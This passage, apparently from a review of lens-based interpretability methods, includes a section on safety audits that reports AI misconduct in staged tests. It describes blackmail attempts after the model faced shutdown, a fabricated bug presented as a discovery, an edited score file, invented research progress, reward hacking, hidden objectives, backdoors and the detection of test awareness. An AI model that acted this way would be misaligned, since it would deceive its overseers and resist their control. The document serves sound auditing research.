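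The text used to fit the lens also affects which name appears. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK and decoded the same activation with two Jacobian lenses. The lens fitted on English text gave "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text gave the city's Chinese name. On Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed for only 1% to 10%. English words in a grid are therefore weak evidence that a model uses English internally.

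### Words without relations

A reader can't tell who bit whom from a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the model's state as a loose collection of concepts, and they think it plausible that the model also assigns roles to concepts or combines them into relations. The read-out would omit that structure even if every concept had a single-token name.

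A slice plot can also omit whether the prompt asked for a concept or forbade it, so a reader who sees "orange" can't tell from the word alone which instruction the model received. When the researchers told the model not to think about something, its name appeared about as often as when they only mentioned it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant made the name appear less often.

### How much of the activation the words cover

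The 25 or so J-lens vectors typically active in a workspace cell make up only a small part of the activation, so most of what the model holds in that cell lies outside the read-out. In the first third of the model, almost none are active. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation's variance the active vectors explained in the workspace layers, beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. It never exceeded 10%. Variance is based on squared lengths, so a component with 10% of the variance is still about 32% as long as the whole activation. A small share of variance can also matter a great deal, as the swaps along concept probes showed.

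To find out what the rest contains, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations into a few active "features" from a large dictionary. They decoded each feature's direction with the lens and checked whether a few words scored far above the others. After excluding features that mainly trigger the next token, they found that at most about 15% of the features in any layer passed this test. The features that failed included ones for the loop variable in a piece of code, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headers in academic papers. These help the model continue a text correctly but have no obvious one-word names.

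The 15% was measured with the lens, so a feature for an idea with a long name could fail the test too. Sparse autoencoders are imperfect and may combine readable and unreadable content in one feature. The figure is therefore a rough guide to the lens's coverage and doesn't measure what share of the model's concepts someone could put into words.

These features also help explain why some cells make no sense. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary even when an activation is mostly bookkeeping, and the top tokens for the bookkeeping features were unrelated to what those features tracked. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* identifies another possible cause. The lens averages Jacobians over positions where the model does very different things, and some of those Jacobians point towards tokens that the activation does not represent. A reader can't tell from a strange word in the grid which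 cause produced it.

### Breaking lines without numbers

The clearest case of missing information comes from text with a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages of such text and asked it to continue the text, give a character count, or give the first letter of that count.

They recorded every prompt token where a two-digit number or number word was among the top three entries. They then repeated the tasks, swapping each number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties at every position. These are the results for one passage.

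| Task | Normal answer | Prompt tokens with a number in the top three | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks lines at about the right column | 0 | Same line break |
| Give the count | 46 | 20 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | F | More than 20 | S |

The exact counterpart of 46 is 66, so the second answer was off by one. In the third task, the most revealing one, the model never writes a number, yet numbers appear at more positions than when it has to state the count. The model needs "forty-six" as an intermediate concept to reach "F".

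The pattern held across eleven passages. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, but numbers almost never appeared in the read-outs when it was only continuing the text. Unlike the line breaks, the answers to the two questions reliably changed with the swap.

The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because a swap can only exchange what is already present, and there were almost no numbers to exchange. The correct line breaks are stronger evidence, because the model must have had some record of the lines' width to produce them, and the plot of the prompt showed none. The researchers counted only the top three entries at the prompt's tokens, so fainter numbers may have been there. Still, a reader of the grid would have concluded that the model was not tracking length at all.

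The results for grammar are similar. The researchers showed the model a passage after a question that asked it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, the model chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the read-outs. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions in the passage. The model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few positions or none.

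The researchers also found direct evidence of information that the read-out missed. They built a probe for the past tense by taking the difference between activations on past-tense sentences and on other sentences, and then removing the part that J-lens vectors could reconstruct. A real past-tense sentence raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the read-out's ranking.

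The opposite also happened when the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the read-out, but a similar probe for Python code, which picks up the model's other record of the code, hardly moved. The read-out can therefore omit information the model has, and it can include words for things the model was only told to imagine.

### Is the noisy first third real?

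Plots of Claude models have little readable content before about layer 38. The early layers may lack nameable concepts, or the lens may fail to read them, and the statistics behind the layer bands can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is plausible because Yan and colleagues found that the lens's errors grow with distance from the final layer.

One experiment checks the boundary without relying on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a mixture of two countries. They made the mixture at the input, where each token has a fixed vector called its embedding:

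`mixed embedding = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A`

The model receives country B at α = 0, country A at α = 1, and a blend of the two at values in between, which corresponds to no real word. The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and recorded the activation at the mixed token in every layer.

For each layer, they drew a line from the activation for pure B to the activation for pure A and measured what share of the way along it the mixed activation lay. If B gives (0, 0), A gives (4, 0) and the mixture gives (1, 3), the share is a quarter, and changing the mixture's second number would not affect it. The share would be close to α in an early layer that simply passed on the mixture, and close to 0 or 1 in a layer that had settled on one country.

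In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end as α increased, then switched abruptly to the other. The range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42. With the most ambiguous mixture for each pair, the early activations clustered around the halfway point. By the middle of the workspace, most had moved close to one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

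This is good evidence that something in the model changes near the border in the plots. But it doesn't show that the early layers contain nothing nameable, because in the same experiment the lens began to show the country's name after a few layers when the input was not ambiguous. By layer 38, it showed the name even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

The *R-lens* provides the main evidence that the Jacobian lens misses early content. It changes the backward pass to limit errors, treating the divisor in normalisation as a constant, replacing the slope of each curved activation function with a simpler factor, and splitting credit evenly where the network multiplies two signals.

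*R-lens* reports large differences between its lens and the Jacobian lens in some examples. In a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the token "sushi" in layer 2 under the R-lens and in layer 14 under the Jacobian lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first in layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed it there. At "Verona", "Italy" ranked first around layer 5 under the R-lens and below 1,000th under the Jacobian lens. The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens, such as half of the Chinese word for "awkward".

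The slice plot paper concludes that the idea of empty early layers is "clearly false". Its examples do show that early activations can contain nameable information. However, "sushi" suggests Japan whatever the question is, so some of the words in a slice plot may be associations with the current token rather than steps in a calculation.

An ablation test gives better evidence that the model uses a direction. On 30 multihop questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian or logit-lens direction. This was true on all but two smaller models even when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. But the first half extends past 38% of the depth, so the test can't isolate the noisy third.

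The R-lens showed no advantage in the smallest models, though its benefit grew with model size. *U-Space* (2026), which uses lens vectors to detect a model's uncertainty, found no improvement from the R-lens in early layers for that task.

The mixed-embedding experiment and the R-lens results are compatible, because a model can have nameable associations in its early layers and still not settle on one interpretation of its input until about a third of the way through. The noise would then be partly a failure of the lens, while the border would mark a real change in how the model represents its input. The R-lens tests used open models, so it is not known how much readable content the plots of Claude miss.

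### Adding whole words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens for concepts with long names. It has a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led naturally to it but stopped just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last token. They turned the average μ_w for word w into a lens vector, or template, with

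`t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)`

where μ is the average over all the words, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the influence of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Suppose the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and a word's average differs from the overall average by (5, 1). Ignoring λ, the template is (0.05, 1). The second direction dominates because a difference of 5 is small where the typical spread is 10.

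The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in the cells where the Jacobian lens gave only fragments. Its success rate was about the same across names of one to four tokens. The templates also worked for swaps. When the researchers swapped Tchaikovsky's template with Beethoven's, the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

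But templates come from passages in which the model is about to say the word, and like the tuned lens, they sometimes show the answer in early layers instead of the steps before it. A few words also ranked high on many unrelated transcripts, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Near the output, templates are less reliable than the Jacobian lens. When the model's next word was in the vocabulary, it appeared in the final layer's top ten only 67% of the time. Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the full vocabulary takes millions.

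The oracle lens removes the fixed vocabulary. The researchers trained one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template-like vector. They then trained another, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation, rewarding it when a combination of the phrases' vectors approximated that activation. The oracle lens explained on average 31% of the whitened variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, which is the variance after rescaling so that every direction counts equally. This figure is not comparable with the Jacobian lens's 10%, because the 10% is unwhitened and excludes what random directions explain.

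Phrases can restore some of the relations that a word list loses. When the model read a faulty function, the oracle's phrases just before the return statement included the bug, "delete keys while iterating", and the error it would cause, "TypeError: dictionary changed". The model's own continuations at that point contained only the expected "return d", so these phrases were not predictions of the next few words. At most positions, though, the oracle did describe upcoming text.

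The oracle lens takes much more compute than the other lenses because it requires training two extra models. It also learns from templates, so it may inherit their faults. Because it produces fluent phrases, it may also add details that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers suspect this risk is lower than in systems that train both models together, because they freeze the reconstructor before training the oracle, but they did not test this.

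Gong and colleagues offer Concept Lens, an alternative that needs less computation and starts from the fragments that an ordinary lens finds. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to infer "black hole" as an intermediate step toward "event horizon", and the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth. Concept Lens gives such fragments and the original prompt to the model, which proposes longer names. Concept Lens then prompts the model to remember each candidate while reading an unrelated sentence, derives a vector from the resulting activations, and compares it with the activation under study.

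On 2,400 prompts and five models, the method placed the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. The template lens reached 21.7%. Adding the right answer to the list of candidates raised the rate to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens, so the main weakness is finding the right candidate. The model is given the prompt when it proposes names, so a plausible candidate may come from the text, and only the comparison step ties it to the activation.

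### Explaining the score behind a word

Even a complete single-token word can be ambiguous. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix for both insects and software faults, so its score doesn't show which meaning raised it. *Sparse Readout Prism* trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. Each token's row becomes a sum of shared features and a remainder, and the token's score splits into corresponding parts.

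For the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features accounted for 20.43 points and the remainder for −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects. In a test with ambiguous words, eight features per meaning identified the right meaning 80% to 92% of the time on three models. The rate was about 41% when the researchers shuffled the meanings during feature selection.

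The method also makes some disagreements between lenses look less serious. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both the English and the Chinese name. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the leading feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. So some disagreements are differences of spelling or language, but many are not.

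The explanations are approximate. Across six models, the features reproduced 72% to 81% of score differences with the right sign and an error less than half the original difference. The features also depend partly on the training run, so two dictionaries can divide the same score differently. The method doesn't change the lens, so it can clarify the words in a cell but can't recover information the lens has lost, such as the line width in the wrapped text.

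## What have these read-outs shown in safety audits?

AI companies usually audit a model before release by putting it in staged situations that tempt it to lie, cheat or resist its operators. An auditor who sees only the model's writing can miss a motive that doesn't appear in the text, or a suspicion that the situation is staged. Anthropic's researchers therefore applied the Jacobian lens to six cases from their audits of Claude models. They picked the cases themselves, so the results are examples of what the lens can find and don't measure how often it does so.

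### The blackmail test

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The researchers decoded the activations at selected points in the transcript, all before the model had written anything.

| What the model had just read | Words in the read-out |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black", "compromise", "scandal" |
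| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| A timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
| Everything before its own turn | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

The researchers interpret this sequence as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, treating the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion. But Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs on six versions of the prompt, so the last row did not predict its behavior in those runs.

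"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the read-outs early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the situation as artificial. To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers collected 28 tokens that clearly referred to artificiality, such as "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark", from the top 20 entries of the read-outs on the six prompts. They then ablated the directions for these tokens in the workspace layers at every position and ran each prompt 30 times.

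| | Ordinary runs | Runs with the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had no effect on blackmail, all thirteen attempts would fall in the ablated runs only about once in 10,000 times. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which may overstate the evidence because there were only six prompts. The comparison also doesn't show whether removing 28 unrelated directions would have had a similar effect.

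Part of the drop from 71% to 3% could be only a change in vocabulary, which is a known problem with ablation in long answers. However, the list did not include "test", the word the model typically used when it voiced its suspicion ("clearly a test of my ethics"). Removing "testing" probably weakened "test" too, but the model still had other ways to express the idea.

In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused and wrote that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one of the causes of its good behaviour. For an auditor, the thirteen attempts matter more than the words in the read-out, because nothing in the ordinary runs suggested that the model would attempt blackmail.

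### Fake search results and a fake bug

In another case, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fake search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model left these claims out of its reply and described interpretability progress that it had made up.

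The model's reply left out bad news about its maker, which could look like a cover-up. The read-out fits a more innocent explanation, that the model took the search results for a prompt injection and ignored them. Within those results, the read-out was full of "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", along with the Chinese character for "fake". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure" appeared at the question mark. The researchers think the first set of words explains the omission, but they describe no ablation or swap that tests this. Even if they are right, that explanation doesn't excuse the progress the model invented.

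The four remaining cases come from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the read-out at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. "Fake" then filled the read-outs throughout the passage where the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt.

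"Fake" is more useful than "panic". A "kernel panic" is the standard name for a fatal operating-system crash, so "panic" may come from the topic and have nothing to do with the model's state. "Fake" has no such technical meaning here, and it appeared at the action it describes. It still needs context, because an automatic alarm for "fake" would go off both in the search case, where the word described something the model had received, and in the coding case, where it described something the model was making.

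The other three cases were similar. When the model edited a score file instead of improving the system that the score measured, "manipulation" appeared in the read-out as it typed the false values. When it had a subagent approve its action and treated that as a human's approval, "fake" and "fraud" appeared. When it silently corrected a tool's wrong output, "hiding" appeared before the output had arrived. The researchers attribute this early "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" appeared right after the wrong output and is better evidence about the correction.

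### Models with a planted flaw

In these cases nobody knows for certain what the model was representing. Researchers can check the read-outs against a known flaw by using a model organism, which is a model they have trained to have that flaw.

The first model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking. The researchers compared four checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training. The first was an ordinary baseline. The second had been trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, the third had also gone through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the fourth had then received safety training. The safety training made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved as a coding agent.

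The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half for code that would pass a test shown in the prompt. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the workspace layers. They checked the colon after "Assistant", the word "I" that they forced the model to begin with, and the first 20 tokens the model wrote freely.

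One prompt was a request for a function to check credit-card numbers. At the forced "I", the baseline's read-out contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the read-outs from the other three checkpoints contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately". Across all 40 prompts, the other checkpoints had many deception words at this position and the baseline had almost none. The signal was weaker in the text the model wrote freely, and it was absent from every checkpoint on non-coding prompts.

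The researchers interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent. The second checkpoint complicates this interpretation because the words were already common then, when the model had trained on the documents but had not yet practised cheating. Documents about cheating on code could teach a model to associate coding with cheating, whether or not it intends to cheat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so the read-outs changed along with the behaviour.

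Anthropic created the second model organism for an earlier study, in which four teams investigated it in a blind auditing game. The model had learned that the systems scoring its answers during training had biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. Researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies.

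The prompts included neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on a bias ("Give me a recipe for banana bread") and questions about the model itself. The words appeared for all three kinds of prompt, most often for the requests that touched on a bias. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, applied to the flawed model at the same positions, showed neither word.

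This is a cleaner result than the one for reward hacking, because nothing in a multiplication question suggests "reward" or "bias". But the words appeared among more ordinary ones such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", so they could easily be missing from a grid that shows only the top word. The researchers also knew which words to look for, but someone using the lens for screening, as they suggest, wouldn't.

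*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests a related kind of screening, for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, such as a fixed reply or compliance with harmful requests, that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The auditor has the suspect model and the public model it came from, but doesn't know the trigger. The method decodes the difference between the two models' weights, so it doesn't need the trigger. With the J++ lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The scoring used target words chosen in advance, so this result doesn't show that an auditor would have picked the right word out of the list.

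The study also included controls that the two tests on model organisms lacked. For every backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes were false detections. In one, the trigger ranked just as high in the harmless control, because both models had learned to recognize it. A similar control for the reward-hacking model would have been a model trained on the same subject matter but not to cheat.

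Someone who wants to hide a backdoor can also defeat the method by rearranging the model's hidden units. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. They also filter out spurious words after decoding, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

### Before and after post-training

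Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. Anthropic's researchers compared a production model with its base model to see how post-training changes the read-outs.

In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. These are the leading words at "is" in layer 58, while the model is still reading the user's message.

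| Dose | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| 8,000 mg | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" | "pain", "now", "feels" |

The design is strong for such a small example because only the dose changes between the rows, so the post-trained model's words must depend on the dose. The base model gave similar answers in these comparisons, so it can respond to the user's situation.

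The researchers repeated the comparison on three small sets of prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, and the researchers tracked "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". In ten, the user described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. In seven, the user asked the model to choose something and keep it secret for now, and the researchers tracked the item it later named. The relevant words ranked high in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they ranked much higher in the post-trained model than in the other.

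The researchers conclude that post-training fills more of the model's internal state with the assistant's point of view. The sets are small and the researchers chose most of the words by hand, so this may not hold for every kind of reaction. The finding still gives auditors a practical reason to decode the user's message as well as the reply, because the internal state may already contain an assessment of danger before the reply begins.

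### Measuring suspicion of a test

Reading individual plots doesn't show how often a model suspects a test. For that, Anthropic's researchers reduced each position to one number. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the read-out, subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the workspace layers:

`score = mean over layers [mean log p(test words) − mean log p(control words)]`

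The subtraction matters because a lens sometimes puts nearly all the probability on one word, which lowers the probability of every other word. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the two words are typically about 2.7 times as probable as the control words. Each extra point multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

The researchers first compared the score with the verdicts of natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) on transcripts of Opus 4.6. An NLA describes an activation in sentences, and a language model then judges whether the description presents the situation as a test. Out of about 94,000 positions at the start of the model's turns, the NLA method flagged 198 as cases of unspoken suspicion. The score distinguished these 198 from 594 unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position had a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3%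 of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

The relationship is clear but too weak to use as an alarm. At this AUC, a cutoff that caught 80% of the flagged positions would typically also catch about 25% of the others. Over the whole set, it would raise more than 23,000 alarms, of which about 158, or one in 150, would be at flagged positions.

The NLA verdicts aren't ground truth either. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an NLA consists of two language models, one that describes an activation and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions of the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they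 checked their case studies with other methods. The 0.853 therefore measures agreement between two imperfect instruments and doesn't show which one is wrong when they disagree.

Three further tests don't rely on the NLA verdicts. In the first two, the researchers changed something and observed the effect on the score, and in the third they compared existing transcripts.

- **Steering.** They pushed the model's activations towards "test" or towards "ordinary conversation" while it completed six sets of evaluations. The score moved in the expected direction on all six.
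- **Realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to look like real use, without changing the task. The average score fell in all eleven, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.
- **Real use.** They compared sixteen evaluations with internal conversations and coding sessions, whose scores centred near 1. The highest evaluations, including the blackmail test, were two to three points higher. But only ten of the sixteen scored above the conversations, and twelve above the coding sessions.

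The rewriting test is probably the most useful to an auditor because it compares two versions of the same task. An absolute score is harder to interpret. The researchers point out that "fictional" could rank high because someone is discussing a novel, and they present the score only as a proof of concept.

An outside test gave much weaker results. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to be able to check, for each prompt, whether a model believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that write "§" in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to add the symbol without discussing the evaluation. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using methods built on the original model,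 which had not been trained on the symbol's meaning.

The lens worked best just before the model began reasoning. The table gives the AUC at that point for Anthropic's word score and for a second score, which uses longer word lists and subtracts words about ordinary use from words about evaluation.

| Prompts | Anthropic's score | Longer word lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
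| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Anthropic's score was close to chance on three of the four sets. The longer lists did better, with a median of 0.717, compared with 0.661 for the best linear probe and 0.632 for the best activation oracle, a trained model that answers questions about activations. But 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it came from the best of 22 lens scores at the best of eleven positions. The BBH result is also suspect, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken suspicion.

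The two studies may be measuring different kinds of suspicion. The Qwen model wrote "§" in almost every answer to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in at most 20% of answers on any of the safety tests. The model had mostly learned to recognise exam questions, whereas the words "fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged blackmail story much better than an exam. Telling the model about the evaluation did change how often it wrote the symbol, which nearly disappeared when the prompt said there was no evaluation. The result shows that Anthropic's score needs new words and new checks before it can be used on other kinds of test, but it doesn't refute the score for staged scenarios.

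### False facts and deliberate lies

Researchers have also used lens scores to test whether a model believes what it writes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines models that answer as if a false statement in their prompt were true. Such a model might accept the statement or merely play along. The researchers counted falsity-related words in the Jacobian lens's read-outs, averaged over the tokens the model wrote, and found no sign that the model represented the statement as false. They got a similar result when they decoded only the prompt.

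A low count like this would also occur if the model represented the falsehood in a form that the lens doesn't show. The 2026 study *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* uses a design that depends less on words being missing from the read-out. It has 16 pairs of short records, one for a customer who is entitled to something and one for a customer who isn't. The model has to say whether the customer qualifies, with a prompt that encourages either honesty or deception. The lens measures how far the model's state favours "yes" over "no" at the record, at the end of the question and at the first token of the answer.

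If the model is deceiving, its internal state at the question should still differ between entitled and unentitled customers. The lean towards "yes" for entitled customers should shrink as the model begins its false answer. A model that had misread the record would not show this difference at the question. The matched pairs therefore let auditors distinguish a lie from a mistake, which a list of suspicious words can't do.

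### An automated auditor

Companies increasingly use AI agents to examine transcripts because people can't read them all. Anthropic's researchers tested whether lens read-outs help one such agent, for which they had written their reading rules. They gave it six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and eighteen claims about what the model had represented internally. A language model scored the agent's answer to each claim out of ten, with five points for correctness and five for the evidence.

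| Case | What happened | Claims | Lens compared with NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Model refused to blackmail and never mentioned a test | 1 | Similar or slightly better |
| Poetry | Model planned a rhyme for "grab it" | 4 | Similar or slightly better |
| Tool call | Calculator gave 492, and model silently reported the correct 491 | 4 | Similar or slightly better |
| Changing answers | Model kept deriving 24 but answered 48 | 3 | Similar or slightly better |
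| Language switching | Model answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Reward hacking | Model gave an even number when asked for an odd one | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, which gives the NLA agent an advantage. The lens agent matched it on four cases, which is a good result for a method that needs much less training. An agent that used sparse autoencoders did slightly worse than the lens agent on four claims and better on one.

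In the reward-hacking case, the model had seen a function that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when the user asked for an odd one. One claim concerned whether the model registered that it had met a hidden goal and whether it suspected an evaluation. The lens agent found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and called this weak and ambiguous evidence. That was reasonable, because three separate words don't show who is being rewarded or for what. The agent lost points because the scoring required a more specific conclusion, which the NLA's sentences supplied.

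In the language case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night while their mother slept in the next room. One claim was that the model already represented the user as Russian before it reached "vodka". The lens agent found no words specific to Russian at those positions and answered "no". This answer was scored as an error, but the claim is based on NLA descriptions. Either the lens missed the information or the NLA added it, and a test whose correct answers come from the NLA can't show which. Repeating the audit on model organisms with known flaws would avoid this problem.

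### What a later system card used

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes an analysis of the model's internal activations that uses NLAs but no Jacobian lens read-outs. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where the NLA descriptions differed from what the model wrote in transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model. People then reviewed the patterns the investigator found.

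An NLA's sentences can be easier for an auditor to interpret than a lens's words. In one example, the early version of the model rewrote a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs" the opponent's second version won decisively, although the model had no way to run code. The NLA's description at those words was that the model was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A lens could at best show words such as "fake" and "experiment" there, and the auditor would have to work out how they fit together. The transcript alone is enough to show that the claim was false, because it contains no run.

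## How strong is a slice plot as evidence of what a model thinks or intends?

In one of Anthropic's audits, "fake" ranked high while Claude Opus 4.6 was adding a bug to some code so it could report the bug as a discovery. A reader could draw four conclusions from that word, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the plot |
|---|---|
| The activation scores high on "fake" | Nothing, if the lens and the code are correct |
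| The model represents fakery | Evidence that the score follows fakery and not some other feature of the text |
| The model uses the concept | An intervention that changes the output in the predicted way |
| The model believes the bug is fake, intends to deceive or feels something about it | Evidence of the model's attitude to the concept and, for feelings, a theory of which states are felt |

A slice plot directly shows only scores, which depend on the lens as well as the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the top-ranked words as those the activation would dispose the model to say, on average across contexts. Yan and colleagues reach a similar interpretation mathematically, by treating the read-out as an expectation over future outputs and separating it into predictions of the next few tokens and a sparser set of concepts. A high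 score for "fake" could therefore just mean that the model is likely to say the word soon.

Inferring what a model believes or intends from the ideas it uses is the hardest step. A model can represent an idea while accepting it, doubting it, imagining it or attributing it to someone else, and the word in the cell is the same in every case.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports no signs of disbelief in the read-outs of a model trained to accept false statements in its prompt. The lens can detect disbelief in other models. When the original, untrained model processed a false statement, falsity words rose well above their level without any statement, and a model trained on documents asserting one false fact still registered other false facts as false. These results make the absence of such signs more informative, but it doesn't show that the model believed the statements,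 because the signs would also be absent if the model never assessed whether they were true.

### How often a word turns up by chance

Suppose a plot has 25 layers and 200 token positions, which makes 5,000 cells, and a reader is looking for one word in the top ten. If the ranks were random in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word would enter the top ten once in every 10,000 cells. If the cells were also independent, the chance of finding it somewhere in the plot would be

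`1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%`

Most readers look for more than one word. A reader who would accept any of 20 words, such as "fraud", "trick" or "secret", has 100,000 chances of a match and can expect ten matches. If the words were independent too, only about one plot in 22,000 would contain none of them. Even if the reader counted only words that rank first, 63% of plots would contain a match.

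Real cells are correlated across both layers and positions. Suppose every accidental match fills a block of ten cells. If the average number of matching cells per plot stays the same, there are a tenth as many separate matches, so the chance of finding a given word falls from 39% to about 5%. The chance of finding at least one of 20 independent words falls to 63%, and it falls further if synonyms rise and fall together. Correlation makes accidental matches less common but more convincing, because ten neighbouring cells with the same word look like agreement between layers even though they come from one accident.

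Real ranks also vary with the topic rather than at random. "Fraud" is far more likely to appear in a text about banking than in a recipe, so a rate averaged over all kinds of text is a poor guide to any one prompt. The useful comparison is with similar prompts in which nothing fraudulent happens.

Choosing the cell beforehand reduces chance matches more than anything else in this calculation. With random ranks, one of 20 chosen words would enter the top ten of that cell only 0.2% of the time. Searching over methods makes chance matches more likely again. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, got their best lens result for unspoken suspicion at the strongest of several positions, using the scoring method that performed best there.

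### Pictures from networks that know nothing

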